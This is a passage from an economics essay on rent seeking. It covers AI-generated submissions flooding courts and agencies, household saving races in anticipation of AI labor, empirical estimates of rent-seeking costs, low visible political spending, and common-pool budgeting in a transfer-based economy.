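AI could change a political contest by making it easier to enter, by changing how strongly spending affects the outcome, or by helping officials judge claims. The evidence so far is clearest on entry. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which officials or reputable outside sources attributed a surge in the number or complexity of submissions to AI. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely blamed AI for a 55 percent rise in their caseload in 2025. In 87 percent of the collected cases, people used AI to write the text and handled the rest themselves. Because the paper includes only surges already attributed to AI, the collection can't be used to estimate how much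 of any surge AI caused.

American court records show a similar pattern. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million federal civil cases and found that the share filed by people without a lawyer rose from 11.3 percent before the release of ChatGPT to 16.9 percent afterward. The share was almost flat before the release, then climbed by about three percentage points a year. In two large categories of cases, the paper used writing style to flag complaints probably drafted with AI. About 79 percent of the flagged complaints came from plaintiffs who had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70 percent of the others.

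Under open entry, lowering the cost of entry changes how contestants spend money competing for the prize but not how much they spend in total. That total excludes the cost of reviewing their submissions. Suppose a claim has a one-in-ten chance of winning $200. If writing it takes $60 worth of effort, nobody files it. If AI writes it for $1, filing is worthwhile, and if an official then needs $100 worth of time to review it, society spends $101 on a claim with an expected value of $20. With review costs this high, the total loss can exceed the prize. In the German social court cases, some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages.

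Making benefits easier to claim is not always wasteful. If a law entitles a person to a benefit and the payment takes nothing from other claimants, an agent that fills in the form saves hours of paperwork. Claimants start to compete when the budget is fixed or an official has discretion over payments.

Cohen-Sasson found no sign that AI-assisted drafting helps people win. The flagged complaints cited more law per page, but courts dismissed 61.1 percent of them, compared with 53.6 percent of the others. Plaintiffs won 6.4 percent of judgments in flagged cases and 8.4 percent in the others. With only 47 judgments in the flagged group, that difference is not statistically significant. The comparison can't show what AI did for a given case, because people may now be filing weak cases they would once have dropped.

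Large volumes of text may influence elected boards more than judges. In 2025, the air quality board for the Los Angeles region voted 7–5 against fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters, after opponents had used an AI-powered platform to send it more than 20,000 comments. Agency insiders thought the messages had influenced the vote, according to *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a Los Angeles Times story reprinted by Government Technology. When staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, five replied, and three knew nothing about the messages. Nobody has established how the campaign used AI. The board also faced opposition from almost 40 local governments and a federal prosecutor's threat to challenge the fees in court.

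Officials can respond by giving less weight to volume, which lowers r and gives people less reason to send large numbers of comments. Schmitz and colleagues describe German and Japanese authorities dismissing consultation responses in batches. Governments added obstacles such as fees or access limits in 17 percent of the 84 cases and introduced AI tools in 25 percent. A fee at least raises revenue, whereas a compulsory appointment uses up everyone's time, and both tend to deter poorer people most. Identity checks let officials limit each person to a fixed number of claims, which works like a cap on spending.

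AI could also help officials tell good claims from bad ones. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, apply the weights from the attack-and-defense model to persuasion, so that φ measures how much easier a true claim is to prove than a false one. If AI screening raised φ from 0.5 to 0.9, total spending on a prize of 100 would again fall from 50 to 18. But in their formula, an official's prior bias toward one side reduces lobbying in the same way, so low spending doesn't prove that decisions are good.

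American agencies are still far from screening comments that well. Lee (2026), in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to sort comments by whether they support or oppose a rule. The law requires agencies to give reasons for their decisions, which is hard if nobody can explain how the software reached its conclusions. According to *Tax Regulations* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, AI-generated comments have made it harder for the Internal Revenue Service to identify duplicates, and the agency has no policy for handling AI-generated comments. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would require every agency to adopt such a policy.

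For now, AI seems to have made it easier to bring claims without giving individual litigants a better chance of winning, and officials' ability to screen claims has not kept up. This increases the resources spent on each contest, at least until agencies adapt.

### Saving for a share of AI labor

People may also compete for income from automation before it arrives. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models households who expect AI to replace all human labor at some unknown date. Control of the AI labor, and of the wages it earns, will then go to households according to their wealth on that date, whether through markets or through politics. If k_i is household i's wealth, its share is:

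k_i^λ / (k_1^λ + k_2^λ + … + k_n^λ)

This is Tullock's contest success function with wealth in place of spending and λ in place of r. If λ is 0, every household gets the same share. If λ is 1, a household that is 10 percent richer gets 10 percent more.

Each household saves more to get ahead of the others. Since all households in the model start with the same wealth and beliefs, they save the same amount, and nobody gains a larger share. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, because everyone would be better off if all agreed to save less. With λ equal to 1, households initially save about 80 percent of output, which he calls extreme. Interest rates for one-year loans start at 10 to 16 percent, depending on how soon people expect the AI, compared with about 3 percent when λ is 0. Rates rise this much because a household that lends its money instead of owning capital gives up a claim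 on future AI labor.

Unlike lobbyists, savers keep what they put in. Their money builds machines and factories, which keep producing no matter who ends up controlling the AI. Saving is wasteful here because it postpones consumption for too small a return. Suppose capital yields 3 percent when the interest rate is 16 percent. A household that saves $100 has $103 a year later, which is worth about $89 today at that interest rate. It has lost about $11, whereas $100 worth of lobbying time would be lost entirely. Additional capital raises later output, but each unit adds less than the one before.

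The model probably exaggerates the race. It fixes the total amount of AI labor, although in reality savings could pay for more of it, and it assumes that every household shares the beliefs of people who follow AI closely. Many households also have little to save. The strength of the motive depends on how people expect the gains to be divided. If they were sure that everyone would receive an equal share, the motive would disappear. In Maresca's simulations, households would then consume more than the economy produces for the first 5 to 12 years, running down their capital because they expect to be richer later.

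## Estimates of what rent seeking costs today

Nobody records what people spend on rent seeking in politics, as experimenters can in the lab. Hillman and Ursprung (2016), in *Where are the Rent Seekers?*, point out that governments have little reason to collect the data, since the politicians who hand out favors benefit from doing so. Economists have therefore had to measure rent seeking indirectly. Some have compared how many upscale restaurants and golf courses capital cities have, because lobbyists entertain officials there. Estimates of the total cost range from about 2 percent of national income to a quarter or more, mostly because economists count different things and assume different dissipation rates.

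### Valuing import licenses

The oldest method is to estimate the value of the rents and assume that competition for them uses up all of that value. Krueger (1974), in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*, applied it to India and Turkey, where the governments limited imports by license. A license was valuable because its holder could buy goods cheaply abroad and sell them at home for much more.

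Krueger valued India's import licenses in 1964 at 10.3 billion rupees, or 75 percent of the value of the imports. Her estimate was cautious, because a government committee had valued the licenses at 100 to 500 percent of their face value. Rents from public investment, railways, cheap credit, and price-controlled goods such as steel and cement brought the total to 14.6 billion rupees, or 7.3 percent of national income. She left out investment licenses because she had no sound basis for valuing them.

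For Turkey in 1968, Krueger had actual prices for about a tenth of all imports. These goods cost 547 million lira at the border and 1,443 million after duties and landing charges, and they sold wholesale for 3,568 million. She assumed that wholesalers needed a markup of 50 percent on the landed cost, which left 1,404 million for the license holders, about 2.6 times what the goods cost at the border. Applying that ratio to all imports, which were 6 percent of national income, she estimated the rents at about 15 percent of gross national product (GNP). The estimate depends heavily on the markup, since a markup of 100 percent would imply rents of about 7.5 percent.

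Both figures measure rents, not the resources people spent to get them. Krueger thought it "difficult, if not impossible" to observe how intense the competition was, so she described how it could take place. When officials allotted licenses in proportion to factory capacity, firms had a reason to build plants they didn't need. When officials divided licenses among all applicants, too many small importers went into business. When officials had discretion, businesspeople traveled to the capital or hired officials' relatives. Bribes made government jobs more attractive, so people spent years on extra education or went unemployed while they waited for one.

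In her model, people leave farming to seek licenses until the average pay of importers and license seekers combined falls to the farm wage. If the licenses yield rents equal to the wages of 1,000 farmworkers, 1,000 people who could have been farming are seeking licenses instead. The dissipation rate of 1 therefore follows from the model's assumptions.

### Regulated industries in the United States

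Posner applied the same assumption to American industries in which regulators limited competition. He collected estimates of how much regulation had raised prices in six of them, including 11 percent for milk and 66 percent for air travel. He added the overcharge, which is the prize that firms compete for, to the deadweight loss from customers who stop buying, and the total averaged 20.4 percent of an industry's revenue. Industries with such regulation produced about 17 percent of GNP. He assumed that half of this output came from markets regulated as tightly as his six, which put the cost at 1.7 percent of GNP. For manufacturing and mining, he assumed that prices were 2 percent above the competitive level and estimated the cost at 0.6 percent of GNP.

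These figures come from a 1974 draft that appears to contain a mistake. If air fares are 66 percent too high, the overcharge is 40 percent of the airlines' revenue, yet the draft gives only 20 percent for the overcharge and the deadweight loss combined. The formula seems to subtract the deadweight loss, which is 20 percent of revenue, instead of adding it. Adding it would give 60 percent. Tollison reports that the version published in 1975 put the cost at up to 3 percent of GNP.

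The airlines also show why an assumed rate of 1 can be too high even when firms compete away all their profit. Regulators kept fares up, so airlines competed by offering better service until their costs rose to match the fares. Passengers valued the better service, though at less than it cost, and Posner acknowledged that the spending was not all waste.

*The Social Costs of Monopoly Power* (Cowling and Mueller, 1978) estimated much higher costs for the United States and the United Kingdom. According to Hillman and Ursprung, it did so by counting private firms' advertising as rent seeking. Spending on advertising is a poor measure of competition for government favors.

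### Adding up locks, lawyers and armies

Other economists have tried to add up the resources used in rent seeking. An early attempt, *The social cost of rent-seeking* (Laband and Sophocleus, 1988), used lawyers as a rough measure of unproductive activity. The textbook *No Free Lunch* gives the result as more than 20 percent of American output in 1985. The journal's editor attached a note admitting that the approach had obvious weaknesses but that he could think of no better one.

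Laband and Sophocleus (1992), in *An Estimate of Resource Expenditures on Transfer Activity in the United States*, made a detailed count of spending meant to bring about or prevent any private or government transfer other than trade and charity. For 1985 they found nearly $1 trillion, almost a quarter of the GNP of just over $4 trillion. The share is about a third if one subtracts this spending from GNP on the grounds that it produces nothing. Tollison gives their result as almost half of GNP, which matches neither calculation.

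This method needs no assumption about dissipation because it measures spending directly. Its weakness is the choice of what to include. The total covers locks, insurance, police and the armed forces, and much of that spending is a response to burglars or foreign armies, which would exist under almost any system of transfers. A Foundation for Economic Education review of a later book by Laband and McClintock gives a total of more than $500 billion a year, far below the 1992 figure. An Independent Institute review of the same book points out that defense spending also protects lives and freedom.

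Calculating a dissipation rate also requires an estimate of the prize, which such a total doesn't include. The trillion dollars could be 20 percent or 100 percent of what people were trying to win or keep.

### Shifts in government budgets

Katz and Rosenberg (1989), in *Rent-seeking for budgetary allocation*, estimated rent seeking from the budgets of 20 countries. They assumed that pressure groups cause every change in how a government divides its spending. Suppose a government spends 100 and divides it 50, 30 and 20 among three programs, then changes the division to 45, 33 and 22 the next year. The changes add up to 10, but this counts each dollar moved twice, once as a cut and once as an increase, so the groups have shifted 5 percent of the budget. If the government spends 40 percent of national income, they have won rents worth 2 percent of national income. Under full dissipation, groups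 also spent 2 percent of national income competing for those rents.

Katz and Rosenberg called their measures "indicative rather than conclusive". *Changes in budgetary allocations and international comparisons of the social cost* (1994) objects that the measure ignores differences between political systems, such as how federal a country is, and calls the resulting country rankings "meaningless at best".

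The measure can also overstate or understate rent seeking. A war or an aging population moves money between programs even if nobody lobbies. A program whose budget never changes adds nothing to the total, though its beneficiaries may spend heavily every year to defend it. Missing that spending would be a serious error in a society that lives on transfers, because people whose whole income comes from one program would have a strong reason to defend it.

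In *Rent-seeking in U.S. government budgets, 1900-88*, Scully (1991) applied a version of the method to federal, state and local spending. He found that waste grew from 10 percent of the yearly increase in GNP in 1900–17 to 30 percent in the 1980s. These percentages look alarming partly because they are shares of the increase in GNP rather than of GNP itself. If GNP grows 8 percent in a year, 30 percent of the increase is about 2.2 percent of that year's GNP.

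Scully also counts the general growth of government spending as an opportunity for rent seeking. Suppose government spends 40 percent of GNP, as American governments together did in 1986, and every program grows as fast as the economy. No program has gained at another's expense, but his formula still gives waste equal to 20 percent of the increase in GNP. He acknowledges two other biases. Some of the spending pays for useful things, which makes the estimate too high, and broad budget categories hide shifts within them, which makes it too low. He judges that these two roughly cancel but recommends "healthy skepticism".

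### A model of the euro area

Angelopoulos, Philippopoulos and Vassilatos (2009), in *The social cost of rent seeking in Europe*, built a model of an entire economy and fitted it to euro-area data for 1980–2003. Households divide their time between leisure, productive work and competing for favors such as subsidies and tax breaks. Each household's share of the favors equals its share of all the time spent competing, as in the lottery with r equal to 1. The total isn't fixed, however. The fraction of tax revenue that goes to favors, Θ, rises with the average time households spend competing:

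Θ = θ₀ × average time spent on rent seeking

The number θ₀ is higher in countries where weak laws make favors easier to extract. Neither θ₀ nor the time people spend seeking rents can be observed. The economists assumed that people seek rents during their recorded working hours, and used data on hours, consumption and taxes to infer how many of those hours went into production. According to the model, the remaining 11.9 percent went into rent seeking. Rent seekers took 18 percent of tax revenue, which was about 35 percent of all transfers and 7.0 percent of gross domestic product (GDP).

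Angelopoulos and colleagues say that the 7 percent is also the social cost if dissipation is complete. It is complete in their model because households compete until an hour of rent seeking pays as much as an hour of work after tax. The hours they spend on rent seeking, valued at the after-tax wage, are therefore worth exactly as much as the favors they win. The lost output is larger because an hour of work produces output worth the full pre-tax wage. Labor earns 72 percent of output in the 88.1 percent of working time that is productive, so at the same wage the other 11.9 percent would be worth about 9.7 percent of GDP.

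The results for individual countries differ widely:

| Country | Transfers, share of GDP | Rents, share of transfers | Rents, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 24% | about 0% | about 0% |
| Finland | 26% | 5% | 1% |
| France | 25% | 16% | 4% |
| Germany | 25% | 41% | 10% |
| Italy | 22% | 56% | 12% |
| Greece | 20% | 77% | 16% |

Finland and the Netherlands pay out more in transfers than Greece does but lose far less of them to rent seekers, which the paper attributes to better institutions. Ireland's estimated loss is also about zero, despite a rather high θ₀, because its taxes were low and there was less to compete for. The estimates of θ₀ agree fairly well with a separate index of corruption and government quality. The correlation is −0.81, which is negative because higher values on the index are better.

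It is less clear how far the model can be trusted. One argument in its favor is that it reproduces how much working hours fluctuate. Hours vary about 52 percent as much as output in the data, compared with 47 percent in the model and only 9 percent in the model without rent seeking. But the paper notes that other uses of time, such as housework or education, can produce the same improvement, so the match is weak evidence that the hours missing from work went into lobbying.

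The results are also sensitive to technical choices. When the economists dropped the assumption that public investment makes firms more productive, the weight of labor in production rose slightly, from 0.72 to 0.75, and the estimated share of tax revenue going to rent seekers fell from 18 percent to under 13 percent. The estimate is a rough magnitude at best, because this small adjustment reduced it by nearly a third.

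### How much depends on the dissipation rate

The estimates for India, Turkey and the euro area all start from the value of rents, so it is easy to see what they would be under other dissipation rates. The table gives each loss as a percentage of national income:

| Estimate | d = 100% | d = 50% | d = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, import licenses, 1968 | 15 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| India, rents of all kinds, 1964 | 7.3 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
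| Euro area, favors from the budget, 1980–2003 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 0.7 |

If competition used up 10 percent of the rents, the cost in India and the euro area would be comparable to that of a modest government program, but at 100 percent it would be one of the largest economic problems either had. None of the three estimates provides evidence for either rate. The Indian and Turkish data are prices and quantities, which can be used to estimate what a license was worth but not what people did to get one. In the euro-area model, complete dissipation follows from assumptions about how households choose to spend their time.

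*Empirical Evidence on Rent-Seeking Costs* (Del Rosal, 2019) reviews the studies that examine the rate of dissipation. It concludes that economists should not assume complete dissipation without explanation, because these studies show that dissipation "is far from complete". Del Rosal had already surveyed the field in *The Empirical Measurement of Rent-Seeking Costs* (2011), and still described the cost as elusive.

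Tollison also considers incomplete dissipation more plausible in the real world. He cites an argument by William Dougan and James Snyder that the cost could even be close to zero. Interest groups and politicians would both rather have money than see it wasted, so they have a strong incentive to replace costly lobbying with payments to each other. Tollison says this theory is difficult to state in a testable form.

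The first column is therefore best read as a high estimate of what people gave up to compete for those particular rents. The euro-area figure uses the after-tax wage as the value of their time. The corresponding loss of output would be higher, about 9.7 percent of GDP. The column also doesn't cover all rent seeking, because each estimate omits some rents. Krueger had no figure for Indian investment licenses, and the European model covers favors paid through the budget but not favorable regulation.

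### Lawyers, talent and growth

Rent seeking could also do damage that counting hours or dollars would not capture. If the most capable people in a country go into politics or litigation, they don't start companies or invent things, and the economy grows more slowly for decades. *Rent Seeking in India* describes how people who are quick to notice opportunities will look for them in government offices when institutions make that easier than looking in markets.

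Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny tested this idea in 1991 by comparing growth with the number of lawyers. Tollison summarizes this and similar studies of the United States and groups of countries, and describes as robust the finding that income and growth are lower where there are more lawyers. By some of the estimates, which he calls "admittedly simplistic", lawyers reduce national income by as much as 45 percent.

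A correlation of this kind can't show that lawyers cause slow growth. Ambitious students may choose law because a stagnant economy has few openings for engineers. Badly written laws could both hold back business and create work for lawyers. Tollison adds that people may take more disputes to court because families and churches no longer settle them as well as they once did, in which case the lawyers are doing necessary work. Lawyers also do much ordinary commercial work, such as writing the contracts that let businesses trust each other, which makes a loss of 45 percent hard to believe.

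Scully's evidence on growth has a similar problem. Growth was about 1 percentage point lower in years when his measure of federal budget waste was 5.6 points higher. But the measure divides by the increase in GNP, so slow growth raises measured waste even if the budget hasn't changed. Recessions also shift spending toward unemployment benefits. Scully thought the effect was overstated, but expected it to remain important even at half the size.

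In a post-labor economy where machines did the inventing, society would lose few inventions when a gifted person went into lobbying. Competition over transfers would slow growth only if it drew away capital and computing power that would otherwise have gone into research.

### Which figures apply to an economy of transfers

Krueger's and Posner's estimates measure rents that governments created by restricting trade and competition. Neither involves a large transfer budget, and there is no reason for import licenses to become more valuable because more people live on a basic income. The estimates do show that a government can create rents worth several percent of national income without paying anyone. A society could therefore have a secure basic income and still lose a lot to competition over permits and protected markets. The trillion dollars that Laband and Sophocleus counted is even harder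 to apply to another economy, since nobody knows how much of it would change with the size of the transfer budget.

The euro-area study is the most useful here because its results fit the formula s × c × d. Transfers made up 20.3 percent of GDP, which can stand for s, and rent seekers took 34.6 percent of those transfers, which can stand for c. If d is 1, meaning full dissipation, the loss is 7.0 percent of GDP, again with time valued at the after-tax wage. If transfers grew to 70 percent of income and rent seekers took the same fraction, the loss would be about 24 percent of income with d at 1, 12 percent with d at 0.5 and 2.4 percent with d at 0.1.

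Institutions could affect the loss more than growth in transfers does. Raising transfers from 20 to 70 percent of income multiplies the loss by about 3.5, but the fraction of transfers that goes to rent seekers is 15 times as high in Greece as in Finland. With transfers at 70 percent of income and full dissipation, the loss would be 3.5 percent at Finland's fraction and 54 percent at Greece's.

These calculations hold c fixed, but the model suggests it would rise. When work pays less relative to everything else, households in the model shift time from production to rent seeking. Higher taxes have the same effect, and a post-labor economy would probably have both. The model can't predict how far the shift would go. If labor's share of output is cut in half and capital receives the difference, the equations imply that rent seekers take more than all tax revenue, which is impossible. The rule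 that links time to favors is a straight line fitted to economies in which most people had jobs, and it has no point at which further lobbying stops bringing in more favors.

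## Why visible spending on influence is far below the sums at stake

In the euro-area model, the favors people win through rent seeking equal 7 percent of GDP. In the United States, publicly recorded spending on political influence is about 0.02 percent of GDP. In 1972, Tullock asked why there was so little money in American politics, when campaigns cost about $200 million and federal decisions moved hundreds of billions. Three decades later, *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) found that the gap had still not closed. Candidates and parties raised nearly $3 billion over the two years before the 2000 elections, while the federal government spent $2 trillion in 2000 alone.

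### Recorded spending in 2025

Organizations reported spending $5.33 billion on lobbying the federal government in 2025, according to LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*, which compiles the reports required by law. Companies that hire lobbying firms are supposed to include the fees in their own reports, so to avoid counting money twice, LegiList uses the larger of the company's and the firms' figures for each organization. Candidates for Congress spent another $852 million that year, according to the Federal Election Commission. That figure excludes parties and independent groups, and 2025 was not a general election year.

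Federal outlays were $7.01 trillion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026), so lobbyists and candidates together spent about 9 cents for every $100 of outlays. The Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025) puts the year's deficit at 5.9 percent of GDP. Since the deficit was $1.78 trillion, GDP was about $30 trillion, and the recorded spending was 0.02 percent of GDP.

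The 9 cents is not a dissipation rate, because lobbyists can compete for only part of the budget. About $1.2 trillion of the budget was interest that the government owed. If lobbying could redirect only 1 percent of outlays, the prize would be $70 billion, and the recorded spending would be about 9 percent of that. But lobbyists also compete over taxes, tariffs and regulations, whose value doesn't appear in outlays.

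Single industries allow a closer comparison. The table uses figures that Ansolabehere and colleagues collected for the years around 2000:

| Industry | Campaign contributions, 2000 | Government support or purchases | Contributions as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | $13.2 million | $134 billion in contracts | 0.01% |
| Crops | $3.3 million | $22.1 billion in loans and price supports | 0.015% |
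| Dairy | $1.3 million | almost $1 billion in price supports | 0.13% |
| Oil and gas | $33.6 million | $1.7 billion in energy subsidies | 2% |

Most of a defense contract pays for weapons, so the rent is much smaller than $134 billion. A price support is closer to a pure transfer, and there the gap is still enormous. The economist Thomas Stratmann estimated that without the sugar industry's contributions, the House of Representatives would have rejected the sugar subsidy in 1985 by 210 votes to 203, instead of keeping it by 267 to 146. The contributions came to $192,000, and government auditors later valued the subsidy at $1.1 billion a year. At that value, each dollar contributed would have returned more than $25,000 over five years.

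If political spending reliably earned such returns, far more people would do it. Legal limits were not what held giving down. A company's or union's political action committee (PAC) could give each candidate up to $10,000 per election cycle, but the average gift was $1,700, and only 4 percent of gifts came near the limit. Forty percent of the 500 largest American companies had no PAC.

### What contributions buy

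Ansolabehere and colleagues conclude that contributions buy very little. They surveyed nearly 40 studies of how PAC money affects votes in Congress. In three out of four cases, contributions had no statistically significant effect, or legislators who received more supported the donors less. Their own test used the 0-to-100 scores that the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, gave House members from 1978 to 1994. In a simple comparison, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a score at most 2 points higher, while replacing a Democrat with a Republican raised the score by more than 30. When they compared each member only with himself or herself in other years, the effect of money disappeared.

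"Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?" argues that most donors are not giving to get favors in return. About 21 million people gave an average of $115 in the 2000 elections, which is too little to buy a private favor. They seem to give for much the same reasons people give to charity. Ninety-four top executives of large corporations gave about 0.05 percent of their pay, close to the 0.04 percent of national income spent on campaigns overall. Campaign spending has tended to follow incomes and the closeness of elections, not the size of the government budget. If that continues, a much larger transfer budget would not by itself attract more donations. Some of the money donated would also not be a welfare loss, because donors get satisfaction from giving it.

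This evidence is less informative about lobbying, because almost all the studies look at recorded votes, and a company that gets a helpful sentence into a tax bill before the vote may not need to change anyone's vote. Companies also seem to rely on lobbying more than on elections. In *New Report Exposes Unprecedented Corporate Spending in 2026 Midterm Elections*, the advocacy group Public Citizen counts a record $646 million of corporate money, about an eighth of what organizations of all kinds spent on lobbying in 2025.

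### Favors that voters do not notice

Tullock preferred the explanation that voters punish open favors, so governments hide them, as in his example of the bus drivers on near-empty routes. Hillman and Ursprung call the drivers' gain R and the cost of the unneeded service C. Taxpayers pay R + C, but prospective drivers compete only for R, so there is less rent seeking than one would expect from the budget.

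A hidden favor can attract less lobbying than an open payment and still waste more. Suppose the favor gives its recipients R and destroys a further C, and contestants use up a fraction d of any prize. The favor then wastes dR + C. Paying out the whole sum openly would waste d(R + C), which is smaller by (1 − d)C. If R is $1 million, C is $3 million and d is 0.5, the hidden favor attracts $500,000 of lobbying and wastes $3.5 million in total. The open payment attracts four times as much lobbying, but that $2 million is all it wastes.

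Low lobbying spending therefore does not show that the losses are small if politicians keep it low by disguising favors. The loss then comes from bad policy, which the formula s × c × d does not measure. Hillman and Ursprung see the same pattern in trade, where politicians protect a domestic industry with a tariff even though a subsidy would help it at lower cost, because the subsidy would show up in the budget. Voters still prevent some favors altogether, because politicians cannot disguise every favor.

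### Free riding and broken promises

Free riding, by contrast, reduces waste as well as visible spending. It can happen between groups as well as within them. Hillman and Ursprung mention trade policies that benefit both environmentalists and domestic producers. The group with less to gain may spend nothing and rely on the other's spending.

Politicians' promises are also unreliable. A donor can't sue a legislator who takes the money and votes the other way, and a loyal legislator may still lose the vote or the next election. These risks make spending less effective, which corresponds to a low r in the lottery model and means less waste.

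Even a favor that becomes law may not last, and Hillman and Long note that contestants may have to win it again. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a permanent subsidy that pays 100 a year, starting now, is worth 2,100 today. With a one-in-five chance of repeal each year, it is worth 420, and nobody would spend 1,000 to get it.

But short-lived favors can bring repeated contests. After 1996, American dairy producers had to get their subsidies renewed every year. If contestants use up half of a subsidy worth 100 a year, they spend 50 a year indefinitely. That is worth 1,050 today, the same amount that a single contest would consume if it used up half the value of a permanent subsidy. But when the spending is spread out, each year's amount looks small next to the value of the policy.

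### Costs off the books and rents at rest

Lobbying reports leave out the hours that applicants spend on forms, the factory that a firm builds to qualify for a license, and all state and local politics. Successful rent seekers do not supply this information either, since, as Hillman and Long observe, they tend to credit their success to their own effort and competence.

Still, the missing costs would have to be huge to close the gap. If the true cost were ten times the recorded lobbying spending, it would be $53 billion, or 0.18 percent of GDP. Reaching 7 percent of GDP would take about 400 times the recorded figure. The euro-area model covers more than lobbying, including time that people in ordinary jobs spend pursuing subsidies and tax breaks. Even so, a multiple of 400 is hard to believe for the United States, and it gives some reason to distrust the model's estimate of hidden effort.

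People also spend little on rents that nobody threatens. Nobody needs to spend money this year lobbying for a pension that every party supports, however much its supporters once spent to obtain it. In that case the contestable share c is low, but d may still be high for the few rents that are contested.

Events in 2025 suggest that lobbying increases when established arrangements become less secure. Reported lobbying spending rose by $733 million, or 16 percent, that year. Bloomberg Government found 42 percent more filings on trade and 20 percent more on taxation. The Washington Examiner commentary *The New Golden Age of lobbying* blames arbitrary federal policy, which it says forced companies to focus on Washington to escape tariffs or get subsidies. It adds that long-standing recipients of federal money lobbied in response to the Trump administration's attack on them. Rent-seeking theory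 would predict such an increase, but a single year can't prove the cause, and the increase equals about 0.01 percent of federal outlays.

### Becker's case for cheap redistribution

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1983 that competition between pressure groups keeps redistribution efficient. In his account, deadweight losses make taxpayers lose more than a dollar for every dollar transferred, while recipients gain less than a dollar. Taxpayers therefore have more reason to fight a program than recipients have to promote it, and this advantage grows with the program's waste.

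Wasteful programs tend to fail, as Becker expected. For example, one program that transfers $100 might cost taxpayers $120 and be worth $90 to recipients, while another that transfers the same amount costs taxpayers $200 and is worth $50. If each side acts as a single contestant in the lottery with r equal to 1, recipients win the first program three times in seven and the second one time in five.

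The two sides also spend $51 fighting over the first program and $40 over the second. Becker and Tullock differ on whether to count this spending as a social cost. Tullock counted it, but Becker left it out when he concluded that redistribution was efficient. Becker knew about the omission. Hillman and Ursprung quote a 1985 paper in which he wrote that a proper measure of efficiency should subtract spending on political pressure. He suggested that lobbying rules and limits on campaign contributions might be attempts by rival groups to spend less.

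Becker's argument also requires taxpayers to actively oppose transfers. The economist Toke Aidt showed in 2003 that the argument is consistent only if all groups are organized and active. Taxpayers have a reason to stay passive, and it is strongest when the marginal deadweight cost is high. Becker's mechanism is therefore weakest against inefficient programs, so such a program can win.

### What welfare states show

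Rich democracies already redistribute so much that they should suffer large losses if transfers by themselves attracted ruinous competition. Public social spending averages a little over a fifth of GDP across the mostly rich countries of the OECD, and around 30 percent in France. Much of this money goes to anyone who meets conditions written in law, such as reaching a certain age. Trammell and Ho (2026) point out in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that essentially every developed country maintains large transfers to people whose labor has little market value, especially the elderly. Finland and the Netherlands, for example, have large transfers but small losses in the euro-area model.

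In *Growing Public* (2004), the economic historian Peter Lindert found that countries with larger social budgets had not grown more slowly, and he judged the net cost of welfare states to national income to be about zero. He attributed much of this to how the big spenders designed their policies, with broad taxes on consumption and labor, fairly light taxes on capital, and spending on services such as child care that help people work.

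This result may not carry over to a post-labor society. Countries with honest, capable governments may be more likely to run large social budgets, so the same budget could do much more harm elsewhere. A steady loss also may not show up in growth rates, because a country that wastes 5 percent of its income every year is 5 percent poorer than it could be but can grow just as fast as one that wastes nothing. Several of the features that Lindert praised work by taxing wages or keeping people in jobs, so they would matter little once wages were a small share of income.

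Welfare states also have rent seeking. Hillman and Ursprung cite Martin Paldam's study of Denmark, where a majority of voters gets more from the state than it pays in. Even if no party is willing to oppose the welfare state, groups within this majority compete for their own entitlements. Because the system itself is secure, they are competing over additions to it, and the prize is far smaller than the total budget.

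### If nearly every voter lived on transfers

Voters who pay no tax on wages have less reason to care what a favor costs the treasury. They would care if it reduced the payments they receive, which would be easy to see if everyone received an equal share of a fixed sum. Everyone would also still pay tax under the consumption taxes that Korinek and Lockwood expect, though a tax included in a price is easier to overlook than a deduction from a paycheck.

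Free riding would probably persist, even with much more at stake for each person. In the lottery model, two groups whose members each had $50,000 at stake would spend only $25,000 in total, however many members they had. Recipients could overcome free riding if their associations could collect dues from benefit payments, as many unions collect them from wages.

If owners of capital paid most of the tax, they would be a small group with a great deal to lose, so Aidt's problem of passive taxpayers would mostly disappear. They would have reason to oppose wasteful programs, as in Becker's theory, but also basic incomes, and they could afford a long political fight. New transfers would be especially vulnerable because they would lack the security that old pensions have built up over decades.

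All of these restraints depend on elections. Hillman and Ursprung explain that in autocracies, people can seek favors for themselves from a ruler who doesn't need to hide those favors, so neither accountability nor free riding limits the waste. Trammell and Ho describe a common worry that democracy flourished after the Industrial Revolution partly because elites needed workers, who could strike if they had no political voice. They suspect this view is too fatalistic, since no law of nature prevents a society from supporting unproductive people indefinitely. But today's pensioners live among a working majority who expect to grow old themselves, and no rich democracy has yet tested how secure transfers are without such a majority.

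## Many groups drawing on one public fund

Pensioners, parents, regions and professions would all draw on the same tax revenue if most people lived on transfers. Economists call such a shared fund a common pool. It causes losses even if nobody lobbies, because each group gets the full value of what it receives but pays only part of the cost.

### Paying a tenth of the cost

*The Political Economy of Benefits and Costs* (Weingast, Shepsle and Johnsen, 1981) gives the standard account. Suppose ten groups of equal size share the cost of all public spending, and one of them wants a project that costs $100 million. That group pays $10 million, so it gains if the project is worth more than that to its members. If the project is worth $11 million, the group gains $1 million, while the other nine together pay $90 million and get nothing. Society loses $89 million. If every group gets a project like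 this, each pays $100 million and receives something worth $11 million.

The same incentive makes good projects too big. Suppose the first dollar spent on a region's roads is worth $2 to its residents, and each further million dollars lowers the value of the next dollar by one cent. Spending should stop at $100 million, where another dollar spent is worth a dollar. A region that pays the whole cost stops there, with a net gain of $50 million. A region that pays a tenth of the cost keeps spending until another dollar is worth only ten cents, at $190 million. Society's net gain from the roads is then only $9.5 million.

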